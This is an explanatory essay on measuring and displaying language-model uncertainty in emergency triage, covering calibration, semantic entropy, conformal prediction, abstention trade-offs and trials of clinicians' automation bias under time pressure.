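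Wood's argument depends on users being able to predict what the system will do. A crew's experience, like a hospital's validation data, is of limited use in an untested situation, so training alone would not justify trust. Explanations could help a little if they made behaviour more predictable. In the study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the chain of thought reduced predictors' errors by about a third, although the predictors were AI models and the tasks were not military.

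Two of his other assumptions limit how far the argument applies to generative models. He considers opacity acceptable in air combat between fighter jets partly because he thinks there is little chance of attacking the wrong kind of target. He also assumes that designers will generally set weapons to avoid false targets, even if they miss some real ones. A language model that advises staff on whether an approaching vessel is hostile may have to distinguish between many easily confused targets, and the people who rely on it may not know how it trades off false alarms against missed threats by default.

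## Measuring and showing uncertainty

Staff who cannot find out why a model gave an answer may still be able to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A reliable estimate would let a nurse accept most ratings quickly and spend her time on the doubtful ones. Researchers have four main ways to get one: prompt the model for a confidence level, read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, compare several answers to the same question, or use past cases to turn one answer into a set of plausible ones.

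These methods catch many ordinary errors, but they are weakest on errors that a model makes consistently and on patients who differ from those in past data. When researchers removed key information, the model's confidence usually fell too little or not at all. A system that hands every doubtful case to a person can give that person more work than they can finish in time.

### Why an answer may be uncertain

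In the invented headache example, asking how fast the pain came on would change the woman's estimated risk of a bleed from about 2.2% to either 20% or 0.2%, depending on the answer. This part of the uncertainty comes from a missing fact, so learning that fact removes it.

If the pain was sudden, the 20% risk remains until a scan, and the nurse has to rate her before anyone can do one.

The 20% could also be far from the true rate if the model's training data included very few patients like her, and no one could tell from the number alone.

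Each source of uncertainty calls for a different response, so a nurse can't tell from "80% confident" what to do. If a fact is missing, she can ask for it. If a risk remains after that, she can compare it with the decision threshold and act. If the model's training data included few such patients, she should give its estimate little weight and find someone who knows the condition.

The usual technical terms don't fully distinguish between a fact missing from the patient's record and a gap in the model's training. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as lying in the data themselves and epistemic uncertainty as coming from limited information. Both the missing fact and the training gap could count as limited information. The paper's measure doesn't distinguish between aleatoric and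 epistemic uncertainty.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model to state its confidence in its answer as a percentage. This needs only the prompt and adds a few tokens and a fraction of a second. It also works with commercial models that return only text.

A generative model produces its confidence percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, without using a formula to calculate it. It can also be unclear what the percentage refers to. For example, a model's 90% confidence in triage level 3 doesn't mean that the chance of an emergency is 90% or 10%.

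### Reading the token probabilities

Software can also read the model's next-token probabilities directly, if the provider exposes them. Suppose the answer must be a triage level from 1 to 5. The model gives each level *k* a raw score *ℓ_k*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

For the woman with the headache, the calculated probabilities for levels 1 to 5 might be 1%, 18%, 46%, 30% and 5%. The visible answer is level 3, but the model has assigned a 19% probability to the two most urgent levels. The calculation adds almost no time because the model has already produced the scores.

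A model's token probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, which may not match how often the answer is right. They are especially hard to interpret after a chain of thought, because once the reasoning has concluded "so this is level 3", the model will give the token "3" a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was poor.

Uncertainty is also harder to measure in free text, because many sentences can express the same advice. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has an overall probability of about 12%, even if every likely alternative means the same thing. Averaging over the tokens corrects for the sentence's length, but the score is still lower when the model could word the same advice in several ways.

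These probabilities are also not always available in practice. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*, because the company does not expose the probabilities for those models. A hospital that buys such a model cannot get them either.

### Comparing repeated answers

Semantic entropy gets round differences in wording by comparing what several answers mean. Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second language model then compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. If *P(c)* is the share of answers with meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

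SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose seven of the ten answers recommend routine assessment for the woman and three recommend an immediate scan. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is close to the maximum for two meanings, 0.69, which an even split would give. If all ten answers recommend routine assessment, the entropy is 0, even if she has a bleed.

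This simple version counts answers and needs only their text. A fuller version weights the answers by token probability, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of model and task, entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. These figures may not hold for triage, because the tasks were trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school mathematics, and the models are several generations old.

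The method needs about ten times as much computing as a single answer, plus the computing to compare the answers. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes a Hong Kong triage system that retrieves guidelines and past cases and takes about a minute per case. Ten runs would take about ten minutes in sequence, but could finish in little more than one if the hospital had the capacity to run them simultaneously. The system also runs with randomness set to the minimum, so its answers would nearly always agree and their agreement would be a poor measure of its certainty.

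Consistent mistakes are the method's more serious weakness. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave the asthma patient wrong advice. The versions of the case differed slightly, but the result suggests that answers to an identical, repeated question would often have agreed on the error.

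Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. A 7 to 3 split between levels 4 and 5 has the same entropy as one between "go home" and "scan her now". In the second case, three answers out of ten in favor of a scan could be a good reason to do one, despite the majority.

### Turning past cases into a set of answers

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single confidence figure. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain how to build this set from any model and calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model.

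Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose correct triage level senior nurses have agreed on. For each patient, software records how little probability the model gave to the correct level:

s = 1 − p(correct level)

A high score means that the model was badly wrong. The hospital chooses an error allowance *α*, here 10%, and sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position

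k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

The brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every level with a probability of at least 0.15. With the probabilities given earlier, the woman's set is levels 2, 3 and 4.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains her correct level. This is true even for a bad model, but a bad model's sets are often too large to be useful.

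Building the set takes almost no time once the cut-off is known. Collecting the past cases takes much more work, and having too few makes the result unreliable. With 99 cases, the system's true success rate will usually fall between about 83 and 95%, depending on which patients' cases the hospital happened to collect. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which normally keeps the rate between 88 and 92%.

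### Why the guarantee does not cover every patient

The 90% is an average over the whole population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, the overall rate is still 90%.

An emergency department could have the same problem. Among 1,000 headache patients, 20 might have a bleed. A system could leave the correct level out of the set for all 20 and for 80 others, and still meet a 90% coverage guarantee. The woman's own chance of a correct set could be close to zero.

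More data of the same kind would not turn a guarantee that holds on average into one that holds for a particular person. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for a given individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

A hospital can improve reliability for groups it names in advance. For emergencies, it could set a separate cut-off using only past emergencies, so that the promised rate applies to them as well as to patients in general. With an error allowance of 1%, this requires at least 99 past emergencies. With fewer, the formula gives a position higher than the number of cases, so the set has to include every level. Even with enough cases, the set could still miss the correct level more often for bleeds than for heart attacks.

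The argument about ranks also fails if the new patients come from a different population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as measuring uncertainty on the current data distribution, meaning the mix of cases the calibration data came from. After an explosion at a chemical plant, patients arrive with burns and damaged lungs that were rare among the 99. Staff also write shorter notes and take fewer measurements, so the model's input changes even for a familiar illness. The software would still print a set labelled 90%, and nobody would know how often the sets contained the correct answer until those answers came in, perhaps days later.

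The same change occurs when a military system moves to a new battlefield, where civilian traffic and equipment differ and an opponent can choose tactics that earlier data did not include. Statisticians have versions of conformal prediction for shifting data, but these generally need some information about how the cases have changed. Very little of that information may be available in the first hour of a disaster or an attack.

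The other three methods have no such guarantee, but they can fail for the same reason. For example, a model may generate the same confident, familiar answer ten times for an unfamiliar injury.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten, and compare the two within each band:

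ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

*n_m* is the number of answers in band *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first band is 75% accurate, so its gap is 0.15, and the second has no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A system can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 2% of headache patients have a bleed, a model that assigns a 2% risk to every one of them has a calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish patients with a bleed from those without. Yamin and colleagues found that the reverse, good ranking with poor calibration, is also common.

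*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | Average confidence after the removal |
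|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.04 | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.12 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 0.19 | 37% | 87% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.17 | Conflicting figures | Conflicting figures |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 24% | Nearly 100% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, so stated confidence can be informative in some models. Mistral gave nearly 100% confidence for all its answers, but only half were correct. After the removal, its token probabilities averaged only 66% while its stated confidence stayed near 100%, so the two measures can differ widely within one model. All five models now have successors, and exam results are weak evidence of how a model would perform at a triage desk, where cases are less clear-cut and the correct answer is harder to define.

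### Whether confidence falls when information is missing

After the correct option was removed, GPT-5's confidence fell from 81% to 69%. But it still chose a wrong option 81% of the time, and the share of questions it got wrong with more than 80% confidence rose from about 3% to 19%. GPT-4o's confidence fell by only five percentage points.

The test is an odd way to represent missing information, because it kept all the patient's details. A model could work out the right answer, find that it was not on the list and reasonably not choose "insufficient information". The average confidence also includes cases where a model did choose that option, and high confidence would be appropriate in those cases.

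Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the prompts that clinical details might be missing. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But nothing was missing, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less sure. The result shows that a warning in the prompt is a weak way to make a model cautious, but it doesn't show how the models respond when details really are missing.

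Machcha and colleagues simulated missing information more realistically by using GPT-4.1 mini to delete key details from medical exam questions. They measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal prediction set, with a 10% error allowance. Deleting the details enlarged the sets only slightly. Adding an option to abstain enlarged them more, even when the question was complete. Part of that difference may arise because the model can assign probability to the extra option. Even so, a system is a poor detector of missing facts if its uncertainty increases more when an answer option is added than when a vital fact is removed.

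Human reviewers then judged abstention appropriate for 78% of the edited questions they checked. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where the reviewers would have abstained, and they agreed with 71% of the abstentions it did make. These percentages are imprecise, since they would fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions, but the shortfall is large and resembles the earlier result with shortened headache histories. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode made them abstain slightly less.

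*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from tests of newer models on 50 synthetic patients. The study revealed 25, 50, 75 and then 100% of each patient's record, without telling the model how much was missing. At each stage, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis more often as they saw more of the record, as they should. Qwen 3.8 asked for another fact in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record, and in 50% when it had the whole record and there was nothing left to reveal.

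Given the same facts, at least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, since GPT ran without reasoning and the other two used their providers' defaults. Even so, a hospital that changed its model or settings could see a sudden change in the number of cases that reach its staff.

A missing fact should not always lower confidence. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of abstention assume it should, although the known facts can still be enough for a judgement. Suppose a rule recommends treatment at two points and gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes. A patient with the first two conditions qualifies whether or not she has diabetes. A system that abstained because nobody had recorded her blood sugar would delay her treatment unnecessarily.

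### The price of passing cases on

The simplest rule for abstention is for the system to answer when its confidence is above a chosen level and hand the other cases to staff. Raising the level should reduce the number of wrong answers but give staff more work. How worthwhile that is depends on whether the system hands over the cases it would have got wrong.

Yang and Wu measured the exchange for Qwen by comparing a version that could only decide or abstain with one that could decide, ask or defer. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for the 200 situations.

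| Outcome | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the additional choices, Qwen left 29 more cases without a diagnosis, but it was not much better at selecting which cases to leave undiagnosed. It made only two fewer wrong diagnoses, a difference that could be due to chance, and its accuracy on the cases it did diagnose fell from 77% to 72%. Of the 32 cases it originally got wrong, 14 now ended in a correct diagnosis or a referral to a clinician, but there were at least 12 new errors. Of the 105 cases it originally got right, 43 no longer received a correct diagnosis.

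These results come from one model on synthetic cases, and nobody has established which action was right in each situation. Yang and Wu mention extra work for clinicians as a risk but did not measure it, though their figures can help show how quickly that work might build up.

Suppose 40 patients an hour arrive at a department and the system hands a quarter of them to one nurse, who needs an average of four minutes for each. She can see μ = 15 patients an hour, and λ = 10 reach her. Under the simplest assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from hand-over to a finished assessment is

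T = 1 / (μ − λ)

This gives 12 minutes. If the system hands over 35% of patients instead, 14 an hour reach her and the average time rises to an hour. Above 37.5%, she can never catch up. Qwen left 46% of cases undecided in the three-way test.

In a disaster, more patients would arrive and more of them would be unlike the past cases. A cautious system would therefore hand the largest share of its cases to staff when they had the least time. The department could lower the confidence level to keep the queue from growing, but the model would then give more answers on the patients least like the past cases.

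A better rule would take the person's ability and the delay into account. Let *m* be the chance that the model is right about this case, *h* the chance that the person would be, *L* the harm from a wrong answer and *D* the harm from the wait. Handing over is worthwhile when

(h − m) × L > D

If the nurse would be right 90% of the time and the model 80%, handing a case over is worthwhile only if the wait does less than a tenth of the harm of a wrong answer. A longer queue increases the harm from waiting, *D*, so fewer cases are worth handing over. Low model confidence alone doesn't justify a handover, because if the case is equally hard for the nurse, passing it to her adds a delay without making a correct answer more likely.

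*m* and *h* are hard to estimate, especially for rare emergencies. A department could reduce the harm from waiting by giving a provisional urgent rating to every patient the system hands over, but if that is a third of all arrivals, the rating will soon be of little use for deciding whom to see first.

### What to show a hurried reader

A good uncertainty estimate helps only if the person using it understands it. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes a system that shows a confidence label of high, medium or low alongside its triage rating and written reasons. The label is meant to help clinicians decide which ratings need a closer look. The evaluation used past records, so no nurse had to act on the labels.

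There seems to be little direct evidence on how hurried staff read such displays. The studies of calibration and abstention scored the models' outputs but did not show them to clinicians. The choice between formats therefore rests mostly on what a nurse could learn from each one and how it could mislead her.

A word such as "medium" is quick to read, but one nurse may take it to mean a 75% chance and another only a little over 50%. A percentage is more exact, which is a disadvantage if the model is poorly calibrated. Mistral's "99%" would have been more misleading than no number at all. A report that seven out of ten runs agreed is accurate, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for a 70% chance that the answer is right.

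A conformal set is harder to misread in this way. "Level 2, 3 or 4" clearly shows that the system has not narrowed the answer to one level, but it leaves the nurse to choose among them. If most patients get a set that wide, she will probably stop looking at the sets.

Unlike the other formats, a list of missing facts shows her what to find out next. She can read "Speed of onset not recorded" in about two seconds and resolve it with one question. But the list can be wrong, particularly if the model writes it. In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen reached the correct diagnosis in 44% of cases after receiving a fact it had chosen and in 38% after receiving one picked at random, a difference that could be due to chance. When the record was already complete, it still asked for more information half the time.

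Clinicians could write a short checklist for each dangerous complaint, and software could check the note for each item. The checklist for headache would include speed of onset. The software would show a missing item only if the answer could change the rating. This would reveal gaps that a free-text prompt leaves hidden. It would not detect false entries or warn that the model's training data included few similar patients, so a department would still need another way to flag unfamiliar cases.

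A trial could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Nurses would rate the same cases under a time limit, and each would see the model's uncertainty as a word, a percentage, a set of levels or a list of missing facts. The cases would have to include confident errors as well as doubtful answers, because a display that works only when the model's confidence is justified could do harm when it isn't. The researchers would record how long each nurse took, whether they chose the right level, and whether they asked about the suitcase.

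## How people review model advice under time pressure

A nurse may accept a model's wrong rating even when she knows enough to reject it. Researchers study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it. In recent trials with language models, physicians did much worse when the advice contained errors, even after training in how to evaluate it.

Most of those physicians had several minutes per case. A few experiments have varied the time, and in some, people in a hurry relied more on the advice, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. But nurses in three busy emergency departments seem to have done better with advice from a simpler kind of model, so advice can help even with little time to review it.

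### The steps of a review

In this invented example, the model rates the woman with the headache at level 4. In a full review, the nurse notices the rating, forms her own view, compares the two, looks for the reason if they differ, and acts. Those steps might change depending on how much time she has.

| Step | With five minutes | With thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the advice | Reads the rating and the reasons | Reads the rating and the first line of the reasons |
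| Form her own view | Questions the woman and settles on level 2 | Starts from level 4 |
| Compare | Sees a difference of two levels | Has no view of her own to compare |
| Find the reason for the difference | Finds that the note doesn't mention speed of onset | Confirms that the vital signs are normal, as the model wrote |
| Act | Changes the rating to level 2 | Accepts level 4 |

The hospital would record a completed review in both cases, but in the shorter review the nurse checked the model's explanation instead of making her own assessment.

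*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to check. Triage is especially prone to this problem. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) notes that nurses assign the urgency level within minutes of a patient's arrival, when time and information are most limited.

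Fluent text may add to the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It is a position paper, mainly about AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong rating, either as a bare number or with a well-written paragraph, under the same time limit.

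Most experiments test whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss problems that a system fails to flag. If a model runs in the background and flags only doubtful ratings, a nurse has no alert to review when the model misses a case.

### Trials with deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

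Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The participating physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice that included errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

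These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If physicians with the flawed set did as well as the other physicians on the three cases with sound recommendations, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7).

The trial had no group without ChatGPT. Good advice may have helped the comparison group do better than its members could alone, so part of the gap between the groups could come from a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that wrong advice does cause harm. In the simulated diagnosis study it describes, which involved 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

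A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

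A nurse could read a traffic light in a second, so this remedy would suit emergencies better than a long explanation. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error, and they may be better at detecting errors that researchers have inserted than errors they would make themselves. Since models often share mistakes, as they did in the triage conversations, all three could give the same mistake a green light.

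These trials also allowed far more time than a triage desk does. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The results show that training and ample time do not reliably protect people from wrong advice, but they do not show how much worse the problem becomes when time is short.

### Earlier trials on respiratory failure and cardiac arrest

Two well-known earlier trials used predictive models that did not generate text. In the first, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing carbon dioxide. Without a model, the clinicians identified the cause correctly 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw a visual explanation of each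 prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without a model. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

A reader who studied the explanations closely could have noticed the bias, but the explanations did not undo the harm. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, concludes that safety evaluations should also cover the risk that plausible advice sways a physician toward the wrong decision.

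Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested machine alerts in real emergency calls in Copenhagen. Their software analysed live calls for signs of cardiac arrest, where minutes without treatment can be fatal. When it found them, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher received an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

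The software detected most cardiac arrests, but dispatchers already recognised most of the ones it found, so an alert could change few decisions. Only about one in eight of the calls it flagged was a confirmed arrest. Dispatchers who receive many false alerts may reasonably pay less attention to later ones, although the trial did not show whether this happened. An alert's value depends on the cases that people would otherwise miss, so the model's accuracy alone is not enough to judge it.

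Later trials with language models add free-text advice and examine more closely when people change their minds, but most still use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is an exception, because its AI made suggestions while physicians were still talking to simulated patients. It too found signs of overreliance.

### When citations make wrong advice convincing

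Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied advice with links to its sources. They asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

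Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was initially right, and abandoned their own answer in 35.4% of cases where only they were initially right.

The citations made a large difference:

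| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's answer when only the model was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations, because the model was right more often when its citations seemed to support its answer. However, citations misled them when the cited passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. This happened even though the physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, which a busy nurse would not have to do.

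The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, and physicians rated that quality after seeing the model's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the cited text. The study therefore doesn't prove that the citations changed physicians' minds.

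The two rates help explain how a system can raise accuracy overall but be dangerous for some patients. Let *a* be the share of cases in which people adopt good advice that they need, and *b* the share in which they abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The change in accuracy is roughly

Δ = P(only the model is right) × a − P(only the person is right) × b

In this study, only the model was right in 171 of the 736 decisions, and only the physician was right in 48. The formula gives a gain of 14.9 − 2.3 = 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points because physicians also changed six right answers to wrong ones in other cases.

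At these rates, advice lowers accuracy when cases where only the person is right outnumber cases where only the model is right by more than 1.8 to 1 (0.643 / 0.354). The ratio was far lower for the skin disease questions as a whole. It could exceed 1.8 for one type of emergency, such as the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health repeatedly underrated. With the model's advice, a nurse who would have recognised that emergency might lose accuracy on those patients while gaining it on everyone else.

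More reasoning from the model does not reliably make up for biased advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians. Biased output greatly reduced that benefit, and additional chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it.

### How a time limit changes reliance

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI model that counts cells and generates no text. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

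An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common genetic test. The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. This happened in about 7% of all assisted estimates. That total includes images for which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the share of wrong advice that experts followed.

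These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but the estimates were further from the truth. A common measure of how far people move towards advice is

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert settles on 30%, then ω is 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, the expert has also crossed the 25% line and turned a right answer into a wrong one.

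Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate. Its influence increased under time pressure. They call this anchoring, but acknowledge that moving halfway towards independent advice can be sensible. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI, which also made up for some of the accuracy that their unaided estimates had lost under the time limit. But people rely more on the advice when they have less time to check whether it is wrong.

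Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. The difference may depend on which part of the review is shortened. With less time to examine the case, people have a weaker view of their own to set against the advice. If they have already answered and have less time to reconsider, they may keep their answer.

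### Advice before or after a person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing the advice later helps. Members of the public prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using a set of rules for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason that participants could check.

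In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. Half of the participants saw timers that recommended spending at most 60 seconds per puzzle. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with half a point for an acceptable medicine.

| Type of help | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation |
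|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | Not applicable |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after answering. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster but followed more bad recommendations than people who answered first. Both groups scored about the same, so a hospital that measured only accuracy and speed would see an improvement and miss that people were following more bad recommendations.

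The 14 seconds saved per puzzle could matter a lot when people are waiting. Suppose 60 cases an hour reach one person who works at the speeds in the table. By the queueing formula used earlier for abstention, the average time from arrival to answer is about 2 minutes if the person sees the advice first and 11 minutes if they give their own answer first. With only 30 cases an hour, both averages are below 2 minutes. A rule that nurses rate patients before seeing the advice could therefore add little delay in quiet periods but cause long waits in a rush, which is also when nurses rely most on advice.

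It might help to apply the answer-first rule selectively. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, those who followed it most averaged 0.55 on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 0.70 when they answered first. The other participants gained little from answering first on these puzzles. These comparisons are exploratory, and a hospital would need a reliable way to recognise a hard case before anyone had assessed the patient.

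An earlier experiment by the same researchers did not find a significant increase in overreliance under time pressure. Its 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and they kept working quickly in untimed blocks that followed timed ones. If emergency staff do the same, a quiet shift may not restore careful review by itself. But the alien puzzles required no medical knowledge, involved no danger, and gave participants all the facts on the screen. An experienced triage nurse may form a view almost immediately, in which case recording it before seeing the model's advice would take her only a few seconds.

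Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues, who varied the time for each stage separately. Less time to examine the problem did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to revise the first answer usually reduced it. Recording a first answer can thus help people keep a right answer, but it can also make them slow to correct a wrong one.

### A triage tool that helped nurses

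The best evidence that model advice can help in a real emergency department comes from an evaluation that Taylor, Chmura and colleagues first published in *NEJM AI* in February 2025 and Xi summarised in September 2026. With the tool, nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the departments faster.

Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes the tool as a system based on decision trees, so it does not generate its advice as a language model does. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic analysis of the same rollout, reports that each hospital had its own machine-learning model. Each model uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. Fixed rules then convert these probabilities into a recommended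 triage level from 1 to 5.

The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation derived from Shapley values, the same method that attributed the headache rating to the husband's remark. Software turns the values into plain language, so the explanation is based on a calculation, unlike the reasons a language model writes. Nurses can choose a different level.

The researchers compared the 180 days before and after each of three emergency departments in one American health system introduced the tool, at different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after statistical adjustment the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that reduction to the tool. The share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

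By subtraction, the share of patients at the two most urgent levels fell slightly, from about 27% to 25%. Nurses therefore seem to have found more of the critically ill patients without assigning a larger share of all patients to those levels. This suggests that they got better at telling critically ill patients from others, rather than just lowering their threshold for urgency.

A before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes. Staffing, patient mix and the effects of the pandemic all changed during those years, and statistical adjustment may not account for everything. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the tool. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed AI support for nurse triage because they thought its integration into nurses' everyday work and its effect on patients' outcomes were still poorly defined.

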